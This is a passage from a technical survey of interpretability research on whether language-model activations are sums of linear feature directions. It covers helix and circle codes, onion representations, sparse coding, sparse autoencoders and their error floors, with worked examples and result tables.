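Here each zi(x) is a short list of numbers, and Vi is a matrix with one column for each number. The weekday contributes two numbers and two columns. The expression is still a sum of single directions when written out column by column, so the new form only adds a claim about which directions belong together. Engels and colleagues therefore call their circles linear in the sense that they lie in a small linear subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

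### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more elaborate curve in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They modeled the activation vector for a whole number *a* as a fixed matrix times a vector of nine functions of *a*, which are *a* itself and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, and the position on the T = 10 circle gives the last digit of *a*. With only one such pair, the curve would be an ordinary helix, a circle stretched out along a line.

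Numbers on the dials can be added by adding their angles. On the dial with period 10, 47 is at 252 degrees and 38 is at 288 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 85. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, since cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v, so the computation is nonlinear even though the code it uses is linear in the multi-dimensional sense.

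To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum and inserted the fitted vector for a number from another sum. They measured how much this raised the logit of the other sum's answer. At the best layer of GPT-J, one of the three models, inserting the real activation vector raised it by 8.34. The nine-function helix raised it by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit the numbers in any order.

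The helix did less well on other problems. It scored 5.16 on multiplication by 1.5, against 6.65 for principal components, and it also scored lower on integer division and on solving x − a = 0. The models probably represent numbers with further structure that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark count their result as evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis. They are right if that form requires "the number 47" to be one feature on one line. The multi-dimensional form can accommodate the result by treating the helix as a nine-dimensional feature.

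### Storing position as size

A result from a much smaller network is harder to reconcile with linear representations. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to memorize and repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single vector, so by the end of the input this vector has to hold the whole sequence.

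The simplest linear solution gives each position its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues tested for this by learning a rotation of the vector, swapping the coordinates for chosen positions between two sequences, and checking whether the network produced the expected mixture. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighboring symbols. Neither scheme worked for the smallest networks, although they repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly.

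The small networks instead use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs and mark its position by size. Suppose that each position has a tenth of the size of the one before. The sequence b, a, c then becomes 1·b + 0.1·a + 0.01·c, where each letter stands for a fixed vector. The network outputs b because it is largest and receives b back as its next input. It can then subtract b, which leaves a as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer at a time. The table shows how often an edit based on each scheme produced the expected sequence:

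| Scheme behind the edit | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each neighboring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared directions, scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues place the onion code outside the linear representation hypothesis, which seems right for most purposes. Position has no subspace of its own, even one with several dimensions, and both linear and nonlinear probes failed to read the whole sequence at once. But the edit that worked subtracts one scaled vector and adds another. The code is therefore a sum of fixed vectors, and it comes close to satisfying the original equation if "c in second place" and "c in third place" can be two features whose vectors point the same way and differ only in length.

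Crowding is part of the reason small networks do this. There are nearly 300 combinations of symbol and position. If features had random directions, eight other active features would produce interference with a standard deviation of about 0.35 in 64 dimensions, but only 0.09 in 1,024. But crowding can't be the whole reason, because equally small networks learned separate subspaces when they didn't receive their own previous output as input.

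Nobody has shown that large transformers use such a code. Csordás and colleagues suspect that these models could develop one, since language models also have to fit many features into limited space, but note that the code suits reading a sequence in order, not looking up arbitrary items.

The bottom row of the table also shows that two quite different descriptions of one network can both pass a causal test. The onion edit works 94% of the time on the largest networks, even though these have been shown to have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think the learned scaling can imitate the way these networks fill one subspace after another.

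### Results on larger models

Most of the newer evidence on large models supports the weak form. Lee and colleagues list studies from 2025 that found linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and of traits such as refusal, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. They also list a 2025 study by Lei and Cooper that found a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B, so curved features occur in large models too. These open models date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind the current frontier.

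Whether a model represents a relation linearly seems to depend on frequency in the training data. According to Lee and colleagues, Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for a linear map from a model's vector for a subject, such as a country, to its vector for a related object, such as the capital. They found one when the subject and object often occur together in the training text, but not for rarer pairings such as companies and their chief executives. This result is about the relation between two activation vectors, so it is only indirect evidence on whether each vector is a sum of feature directions.

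The theoretical arguments that training favors linear features apply to the last layer, whose output the model turns into next-token probabilities with a linear map. But probes and interventions usually work best in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues say it is an open problem why.

Barez and colleagues list further counterexamples from work up to 2026, including nonlinear interactions between features, algorithms that rely on nonlinear transformations, and features spread over several interacting subspaces. The first two don't by themselves contradict the hypothesis about activations, as the helix shows, but the third challenges it more directly.

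### Decoders that can find anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with using nonlinear methods to find what linear ones might miss. It studies a common kind of intervention that tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. A researcher translates the activation vector into new coordinates with a reversible map, replaces some coordinates with their values from another input, and translates back. The test counts as a success if the network's output then matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement. Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations, which amounts to assuming the linear representation hypothesis.

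Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, removing this restriction allows a perfect map between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The key assumption is that different inputs always produce different activation vectors. A sufficiently flexible map can then, in effect, identify the input, compute the required answer, and select an activation vector that makes the network produce that answer. Because the map does this computation itself, its success is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

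This also happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and outputs the one that isn't the giver. With a nonlinear map, the test reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a rotation, the test came close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model, and its accuracy rose as the model got better at the task.

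The test is therefore informative only because it restricts the maps to linear ones, but this restriction also assumes the linearity that one might want to test. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers who use probes debated the same question some years ago without settling it. One of their proposals was to penalize a probe's complexity by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, which is a compression criterion.

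Sutter and colleagues' result casts doubt on nonlinear findings whose decoders are flexible enough to succeed on a random network. The helix is less vulnerable because it is a fixed formula with nine functions, and it failed on shuffled numbers. For more flexible decoders, running the same decoder on a random network is a sensible control. Nanda and colleagues did this for their linear Othello probe, which scored about 35% on an untrained network.

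### Whether the hypothesis can be wrong

Lee and colleagues credit the distinction between the strong and weak forms to the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, who argued against the strong form in 2024. One reason to doubt it is that a long list of linear features is poor evidence that all features are linear if the methods that found them could only find linear ones. Csordás and colleagues make the same criticism of the field's methods.

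Smith's other objection is that a network may have no stored feature corresponding to knowledge that is evident in its behavior. As Barez and colleagues summarize it, features can sometimes emerge from the dynamics of circuits instead of existing as explicit objects. A chess program, for example, may choose a move because a deep search rated it highest. The reasons for that choice may be spread over thousands of steps, with no vector that contains them. If much of the knowledge in language models is like this, a list of directions will omit it, even if every listed direction passes its tests.

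Lee and colleagues are more worried about the weak form. A defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature wasn't one of the linear ones, and a success with one model may not carry over to the next. So they want each claim tied to a feature, model, layer and dataset. In that setting, a feature counts as linearly represented if some linear map predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. It counts as used if a stated intervention changes the output as a change in the feature should.

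This works well for Othello. With a tolerance of 2% and the fifth of the eight layers that Nanda and colleagues probed, the claim about "mine" and "yours" is true and the claim about black and white is false, so there is no need to decide whether "the board" is linear.

Whether the weekday counts as a linear feature depends on how the feature is specified. Suppose the vectors for the seven days lie exactly on a circle. If the feature is the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, the best linear readout of these vectors has an R² of only 0.66, because it can't reproduce the jump from Sunday back to Monday. If the feature is a choice among seven labels, a linear classifier is always right. If it is a pair of coordinates on the circle, a linear map recovers it exactly.

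The definition covers only linear reading, so two features stored in one dimension as h = z1 − z2 would fail it.

The strong form is easier to refute in principle, because a single nonlinear feature would be enough. Confirming it would take a complete list of the features a network uses, which nobody has. In practice, though, its defenders can redescribe a feature that looks nonlinear, as they can with the circle and perhaps even the onion. The redescription takes extra coordinates, which can be counted. A weekday on a circle takes two coordinates instead of a single angle, and a number on the helix takes nine.

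## Rebuilding activations from a few learned directions

A probe tests one labelled feature at a time, while rebuilding an activation vector tests all of its features together and needs no labels. If the hypothesis is right and few features are active at once, each vector can be rebuilt from a few directions in the right dictionary. Researchers must learn that dictionary from the activations, so a poor reconstruction can mean either that the vectors lack this structure or that the learning algorithm failed to find it. A good reconstruction supports the hypothesis only if vectors without the structure would have been rebuilt less accurately.

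### Sparse coding

The classic way to learn a dictionary is sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996. It looks for m atoms, each of length 1, and a list of coefficients s for every activation vector x, that together minimize

the sum over all vectors of ‖x − Ds‖² + λ(|s1| + |s2| + … + |sm|)

The columns of D are the atoms, so Ds is the reconstruction and the first term is its squared error. The second term pushes most coefficients to zero, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for smaller coefficients. The atoms need a fixed length because otherwise doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

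Sparse coding alternates between two steps. The first holds the dictionary fixed and solves for each vector's coefficients, which is basis pursuit with some error allowed. The second holds the coefficients fixed and adjusts the dictionary's atoms to reduce the error.

The penalty also makes the coefficients too small, an effect called shrinkage. If a vector has a dot product of 3 with its only atom and λ is 1, the best coefficient s minimizes (3 − s)² + |s|, so it is 2.5 instead of 3.

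### Orthogonal matching pursuit

OMP limits the number of atoms directly, so it needs no penalty. Given a dictionary and a vector x, it works as follows:

1. Set the residual, the part of x still unexplained, equal to x itself.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every atom, and select the atom for which it is largest in size.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the selected atoms together, by least squares.
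4. Subtract the new reconstruction from x to get the new residual.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after k atoms or once the residual is small enough.

The earlier example of "cat" and "happy" shows why refitting matters. Scaled to length 1, the two atoms are (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707), and the activation vector is (5, 3). Its dot products with the atoms are 5 and 5.66, so OMP selects "happy" first, with a coefficient of 5.66. The reconstruction is then (4, 4), which leaves a residual of (1, −1). The residual has a dot product of 1 with "cat", so OMP adds "cat" and refits both coefficients. The coefficient for "happy" drops to 4.24, the one for "cat" becomes 2, and the residual is zero.

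Suppose the dictionary also contains the atom (0.8, 0.6). Its dot product with the vector is 5.8, so OMP selects it first. OMP then adds "cat" and again rebuilds the vector exactly, as 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (1, 0) = (5, 3). The error is zero and the code has only two atoms, but one of them is wrong. In a plane, any two atoms that point along different lines can rebuild any vector, so an exact fit is no evidence that the atoms are the right ones. A dictionary test is informative only when it uses far fewer atoms per vector than there are dimensions.

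### Sparse autoencoders

OMP has to search the whole dictionary again for every atom it adds, which is slow for millions of activation vectors. An SAE replaces the search with a single pass:

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset from x, takes the dot product of the result with one probe vector per atom, and adds a constant to each of the m results.
2. An activation function sets most of these numbers to zero. In the older design, a ReLU removes the negative ones, and an L1 penalty (the same sum of absolute values as in sparse coding) makes most of the others vanish during training. A TopK SAE simply keeps the k largest.
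3. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its atom, adds up the results, and puts the offset back.

Gradient descent trains the probes and atoms together to reduce the squared error. TopK fixes the number of atoms used and avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, but it counts small and large coefficients the same.

An SAE learns both a direction ai and a probe bi for each supposed feature. It relies on linear representation and also on one dot product per feature being enough for its encoder to detect roughly which features are active.

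*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) places SAEs between two older methods, k-means clustering and local PCA. K-means replaces each vector with the center of its cluster, while local PCA also gives each cluster its own principal components. On 100 points in a plane, TopK SAEs were more accurate than k-means and less accurate than local PCA. SAEs lose accuracy relative to local PCA because all regions of the space have to share one set of atoms. The linear representation hypothesis also requires a feature's direction to stay the same for every input, so local PCA's lower error is no evidence for the hypothesis.

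### What is lost in a single pass

Researchers call the difference between the encoder's coefficients and the best possible ones the amortization gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best coefficients for every vector. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together, an SAE's encoder is not flexible enough to recover every combination of features, even if an iterative solver can.

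In the example with three directions 120 degrees apart, suppose that one or two features are active, with any positive values. Feature 1 is active in a 240-degree wedge, which runs from a3 through a1 to a2. A probe followed by a ReLU is active in a half-plane, so it can't match the wedge. TopK does better because it keeps the two highest readings, which can identify the right pair. Unlike basis pursuit with nonnegative values, it can't get every value right, because the correct formula for feature 1 depends on which other feature is active.

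O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between the true and recovered feature values. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder, and sparse coding, which solves for each vector separately, scored highest. When each method also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the others by more than 10%. The gap was wider in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

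Results on GPT-2 were less clear. For one layer, O'Neill and colleagues learned three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms each. The ordinary SAE had a normalized squared error of 0.061 and used 36 atoms per vector. An encoder with a hidden layer reduced the error to 0.055 and used 31 atoms. An iterative solver used only about 19 atoms but had an error of 0.070, so it is unclear whether it did better or worse than the SAE. The researchers had not optimized this solver for the scale of the experiment.

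The encoder seems to be the smaller problem in practice. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) kept the dictionaries of published SAEs for Gemma 2 9B but replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a greedy solver similar to OMP. With the same number of atoms per vector, the FVU fell by only 3 to 5%.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with synthetic data. Their iterative decoder did well with the true directions but not with an SAE's dictionary, because many of the SAE's atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, which replacing the encoder can't fix. On real activations, they learned a new dictionary with sparse coding and trained classifiers on its coefficients. These classifiers did better than ones trained on TopK SAE coefficients on all eight datasets they tried with Gemma 2 2B.

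A strong solver doesn't make up for a crude dictionary. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) uses activation vectors themselves as atoms instead of learning atoms by gradient descent. It adds a vector to the dictionary whenever matching pursuit, a simpler version of OMP, rebuilds that vector too poorly from the existing atoms. This takes about a million tokens instead of hundreds of millions. On the Pythia models, putting the reconstructions back in raised prediction error about as much as SAE reconstructions did, or slightly more. On Gemma 2, the increase was substantially larger than with SAE reconstructions.

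### Comparing activations with random vectors

A large dictionary can rebuild almost any data to some extent, so a reconstruction error means little without a comparison. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made one of the first careful attempts to provide one in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They ran sparse coding on activation vectors and looked for a measure that would recover the true number of active features on data where they already knew that number.

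Counting the nonzero coefficients overestimated the number of active features. Adding up the coefficients and dividing by the largest one worked better. For example, if three features each have a coefficient of 2, this gives 6/2 = 3, and a few tiny spurious coefficients barely change the result. The preferred measure, the normalized loss, divides the whole sparse coding objective by λ times the largest coefficient, so it also rises when the dictionary leaves part of the vector unexplained.

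On synthetic sums of known directions, both measures were close to the true number of active features when their values were below about 20. Beyond that they leveled off, so they can't distinguish a layer with 50 active features from one with 200. Both measures also clearly separated three sparse datasets from three without sparse structure.

Deng and colleagues then applied the normalized loss to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) of three groups of small language models. The loss was much lower than for vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and fell within the reliable range. They also measured every layer of four small BERT models. All the layers were sparse by this measure. The first layer was the sparsest, and sparsity fell toward the middle layers and rose again near the end.

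Activations need fewer atoms than vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian, which is evidence for sparse structure. But a standard Gaussian varies equally in all directions, while activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Vectors from a Gaussian concentrated in a few directions would also need fewer atoms, so a stricter control would use a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations.

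The other weakness, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge, is that their measures may fail when there are far more features than dimensions, because sums of many overlapping directions start to look Gaussian. Strong superposition could therefore look like an absence of structure. Their result is most convincing for embeddings, where few features may be active, and less convincing for the middle layers of large models.

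### When one direction dominates the score

Reconstruction scores can also be misleading because activation vectors vary much more along some directions than others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined the middle layers of ten language models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are a few enormous values at a few token positions.

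If this direction holds a share w of the variance, the total score is a weighted average:

FVU(total) = w · FVU(along the direction) + (1 − w) · FVU(outside it)

An SAE rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the FVU outside that direction is about 1/(1 − w) times the total FVU. In Qwen 2.5 7B, w was 0.99888 and the total FVU was 0.00037, so the SAE explained 99.96% of the variance. Outside the dominant direction, it left 0.00037/0.00112, or about 33%, of the variance unexplained, which is about 890 times the total FVU.

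Delisle and Tan also compared SAEs with PCA, leaving out the dominant direction. Fixed PCA used the next 64 principal components for every token. Adaptive PCA chose, for each token, the 64 components with the largest squared values. The SAEs used 64 atoms from a dictionary with four times as many atoms as dimensions. The table gives the FVU outside the dominant direction for six of the models:

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | SAE trained without the dominant direction |
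|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.229 | 0.226 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.212 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.210 | 0.208 |

The adaptive column separates a dictionary's advantage of choosing components for each token from its advantage of having more atoms, which need not be orthogonal. Choosing components for each token alone reduced GPT-2's error from 0.545 to 0.362, which is 45% of the SAE's total improvement over fixed PCA. In Llama 3.1 8B, it accounted for only 24%. The rest of the improvement comes from the additional non-orthogonal atoms, as the hypothesis predicts if features outnumber dimensions.

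Some of that remaining gain might also appear on data without features, since a larger set of atoms is more likely to include a close match to any vector. Repeating the comparison on Gaussian data with the same covariance would show how much. As in the example of three directions in a plane, the comparison also leaves out the bits needed to specify which atoms were chosen. Still, the SAE's error is less than half that of adaptive PCA in five of these six models.

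### Important atoms that don't recur

The dominant direction also distorts the usual way of deciding which atoms matter. Delisle and Tan ranked atoms by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set an atom's coefficient to zero. They then trained the same SAE again from a different random start and looked for atoms that matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

In seven of the ten models, the 50 most important atoms recurred less often across runs than other atoms did. In GPT-2, on average 47 of these 50 had no match in the other run, compared with about 27 of 50 atoms chosen at random. The top 50 recurred more often than other atoms in both Gemma models, where the dominant direction holds the smallest share of the variance.

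This happens because TopK allows infinitely many ways of rebuilding one direction. Let v be the dominant direction and a its coefficient. One atom along v rebuilds av with a coefficient of a. Two atoms at 60 degrees to v, on opposite sides of it, rebuild av equally well if each has a coefficient of a, because their parts perpendicular to v cancel. The two atoms can lie in any plane that contains v, and each training run produces a different pair.

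Deleting one of the two atoms leaves nothing to cancel the other's sideways part, which has size 0.87a. Because a is very large, this does great damage and makes the deleted atom look important. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation in four models by removing only the sideways parts of the top 50 atoms. This reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage, even though the dominant direction remained intact.

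An L1 penalty removes the ambiguity because it favors the smaller sum of coefficients, which is a for the single atom and 2a for the two leaning atoms. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 atoms with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

Their main correction, a simpler one, is to subtract the dominant component from each activation vector, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 atoms with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Researchers who already have an SAE can raise the share about as much without retraining by leaving atoms that align with the dominant direction out of the ranking.

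The corrected SAEs also rebuild the rest of the vector better. In Qwen, the FVU outside the dominant direction fell by a third on held-out text, and putting the reconstructions into the model raised its prediction loss 44% less than without the correction. The correction stores one extra coefficient, but reducing the SAE to 63 atoms to offset this preserved 99.4% of Qwen's gain. In the other models, the error fell by only 0.8 to 4.9%. The correction also does little for the dictionary as a whole, since only 44 to 68% of all atoms recur with it.

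Some published SAEs have more trustworthy scores than others. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction was typically 2 to 5% higher than the total error. For Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice the total, and for Qwen Scope about 99 times the total. The Qwen Scope developers had excluded extremely large activations from training, and when Delisle and Tan also excluded about 0.8% of activations from the evaluation, the discrepancy almost disappeared.

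Even a corrected FVU is a poor guide to whether a particular feature can still be read from an SAE's reconstruction. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different linear readouts. For example, one may damage the coordinate that a probe for tense relies on, and the other the coordinate for grammatical number. In GPT-2, adding a term for readouts to the training objective reduced the disagreement between linear probes fitted to the reconstructions and those fitted to the originals by about 11%, without increasing squared error.

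### A floor under the error

Larger dictionaries rebuild activations better, but with diminishing returns. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that the squared error of SAEs follows a power law plus a constant:

error(m) = c + a·m^(−b)

Here m is the number of atoms, and a, b and c are fitted constants. If the trend continued, no dictionary, however large, would get below c.

The GPT-2 experiments by Delisle and Tan illustrate how to estimate such a floor. With 1,536, 3,072 and 6,144 atoms, the FVU outside the dominant direction was 0.176, 0.149 and 0.131. The first doubling removed 0.027 and the second 0.018, or two thirds as much. If each further doubling removes two thirds as much as the one before, together they will remove another 0.036, leaving a floor near 0.095. Three points can't test a formula with three fitted numbers, so this only illustrates the calculation.

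The error also depends on k, the number of active atoms. At 3,072 atoms, raising k from 64 to 128 reduced the error from 0.149 to 0.113, a larger reduction than doubling the dictionary gave. An error floor measured at a fixed k may therefore only mean that k is smaller than the number of active features. If a text activates 150 features, even a perfect dictionary will leave some error when it can use only 64 of them.

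### Taking the error apart

In the paper that tried gradient pursuit, Engels and colleagues studied the error vector, which is the activation vector minus its reconstruction. They used published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In these models, the dominant direction distorts scores little. They fitted the best linear map from the activation vector to the error vector, and called the part of the error that the map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

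The linear map explained a surprisingly large share of the error vector, between 15% and 72% depending on the SAE. For most layers, a single linear probe also explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

In the middle layers, with about 60 active atoms, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, while the linear error shrank. The power law for the total leveled off above the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues therefore divided the total into three parts:

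- **Absent features:** the part above the floor, which a larger dictionary should remove.
- **Linear error:** the part between the floor and the nonlinear error. A linear map can predict it, but the fit implies that a larger dictionary won't remove it.
- **Nonlinear error:** the part that no linear map predicts.

The lower two parts are based on extrapolation. Outside the middle layers, the nonlinear error appeared to fall somewhat as dictionaries grew. It also fell when the SAEs used more atoms per vector.

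"Nonlinear" here describes how the error depends on the activation vector, and doesn't imply that the network has nonlinear features. An SAE is a nonlinear function, so if it selects a wrong atom or misjudges a coefficient, its error is usually not a linear function of the activation vector, even when that vector is an exact sum of directions.

Engels and colleagues checked this with a simulation. They treated SAE reconstructions as if they were activation vectors, because reconstructions are known to be sparse sums. They then added Gaussian noise either to the SAE's output, to simulate the SAE's own mistakes, or to the activation vector, to simulate a dense component, meaning anything that a few atoms can't capture. The estimated nonlinear error correlated strongly with the noise in the output (0.90) and only weakly with the noise in the activations (0.14). The floor's linear part correlated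 strongly with the noise in the activations (0.98).

This evidence suggests that most of the nonlinear error comes from the SAE's own mistakes, and that structure that sparse sums miss is more likely to be found in the linear part of the floor. However, the method did not work on sums of random directions, even without noise, so its success depends on how an SAE's atoms are arranged.

Engels and colleagues also found that a linear probe could predict the squared length of an activation vector almost perfectly. This is consistent with activations being sums of features, but doesn't strongly favor that hypothesis. If features are orthogonal and each is either off or on at a fixed strength, a probe equal to the sum of all the feature vectors gives the sum of the squared strengths of the active ones, which is exactly the squared length of the activation vector. But a compact cloud of vectors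 far from the origin would give the same result whatever its shape, because squared length is then nearly a linear function of position.

### What the floor might mean

Gradient pursuit, a better solver than the SAE's encoder, left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. It should have removed the SAE's own errors if they came mainly from the encoder, so the dictionary is the more likely cause. This fits the finding of Barin-Pacela and colleagues that SAE training goes wrong mostly in learning the directions. Some of the nonlinear error may also reflect structure in the activations. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error left only slightly more variance unexplained than one trained on the linear error (59% against 54%).

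Gao and colleagues suggested that the floor comes from a dense component. This could be noise, a code like the onion representation, or a few directions that are active on every token. The last would be easy to fix, and Engels and colleagues proposed giving SAEs a separate channel for a few dense directions. Delisle and Tan's correction is in effect such a channel with a single direction. In Qwen it removed a third of the remaining error. In Gemma 2 9B, one of the models in which Engels and colleagues found the floor, it removed only 0.8%, so one dense direction explains very little of the floor there. A channel with more directions might remove more of the error.

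The network's predictions depend on the floor, whatever it consists of. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Either one reduced the prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size. Part of the missing content is present elsewhere in the model, since SAE outputs from the previous layer and the adjacent modules predicted up to 10% of the total error.

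The floor is weak evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, because SAEs also fail on data that satisfy the hypothesis, such as the synthetic vectors of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Fitting the same power law to SAEs trained on such vectors would show how high a floor the training method produces by itself. Only a floor clearly above that level would suggest that real activations contain something sparse sums can't express.

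## Curved features and the bits needed to describe them

Some of the error that SAEs leave could come from features with several dimensions, such as the circle that represents the days of the week. But a dictionary of single directions can approximate a circle to any accuracy, given enough atoms, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show whether features are single directions or small subspaces. Counting bits is more informative, because a dictionary of directions and a dictionary of subspaces can need quite different numbers of bits to reach the same error.

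### Covering a circle with atoms

Suppose that activation vectors lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that an SAE can use only one atom for each vector. The error is smallest when it uses the nearest atom. If the vector is at an angle θ from that atom, the best coefficient is cos θ and the squared error is sin² θ. The FVU is then 0.18 with four evenly spaced atoms, 0.05 with eight and 0.006 with 24. Each of the 24 atoms is active on an arc of only 15 degrees, a pattern researchers call tiling.

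If the SAE may use two atoms at once, four atoms pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild every point exactly. (Two would be enough if coefficients could be negative, but most SAEs allow only positive ones.) An L1 penalty still favors more atoms. The point halfway between "right" and "up" needs a coefficient of 0.71 on each, which adds up to 1.41, while an atom pointing straight at it needs a coefficient of 1. Averaged around the circle, the coefficients add up to 1.27 with four atoms, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24.

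In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. (A manifold is a curve, a curved surface, or a similar shape with more dimensions.) As they added atoms, the loss fell slightly and each atom became active on a shorter arc. The loss could keep falling until there were dozens of atoms on the circle.

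An SAE could use so many atoms on common curved features that it never learns rarer ones. To study this, Michaud and colleagues treated training as the problem of dividing N atoms among features. Feature i occurs on a share pi of the inputs, and giving it ni atoms leaves a loss of Li(ni) whenever it occurs, so the SAE minimizes the sum of pi·Li(ni). If every feature is either on or off, one atom is enough for each, and the SAE learns the N most common features. But if a common feature is curved, its hundredth atom may reduce the loss more than the first atom for a rare feature.

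Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of atoms used for that feature. If β is larger than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N, the total number of atoms. If β is smaller, the number learned grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, ten times as many atoms yield only 5.4 times as many features. Even one curved feature can greatly reduce the number learned. In a simulation where the most common feature was curved, with β far below α, and all the others were on or off, an SAE with 100 million atoms learned 3 million features.

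It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms, with β around 0.05. But when the points also varied in their distance from the origin, the loss stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

A likely reason is that an encoder gives each atom one fixed threshold. If that threshold confines an atom to a short arc at one radius, the atom will fire on a longer arc at a larger radius. Atoms along the axes have a threshold of zero and give the right coordinates at every radius. Real features vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument that tiling is not a serious problem in practice.

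They also checked published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B for atoms that point in almost the same direction, as finely spaced tiles would. They found few. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor, but in the one SAE they examined, those neighbors never fired. This check can only detect fine tiling. Evenly spaced atoms around a circle reach a similarity of 0.97 only when there are about 26 or more of them, and seven atoms for the seven weekdays would have a similarity of 0.62.

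### Curved features in Llama

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked at what SAEs do with curved features in a language model. They distinguish three possibilities:

- In capture, the same few atoms rebuild every point on the curve, and there are no more of them than the curve's subspace has dimensions.
- In shattering, almost separate sets of atoms rebuild different stretches of the curve.
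- In dilution, the sets overlap heavily, but no small group of atoms is enough for the whole curve.

On synthetic sums of known shapes, SAEs captured the shapes best when about four atoms could be active at once. With fewer active atoms, they broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, they diluted them.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of several curved features, including years, temperatures and colors, they added atoms one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the explained variance kept rising even when there were many more atoms than dimensions the feature occupied. The SAEs were therefore diluting the curves, even though every SAE in the analysis explained more than 85% of the total variance.

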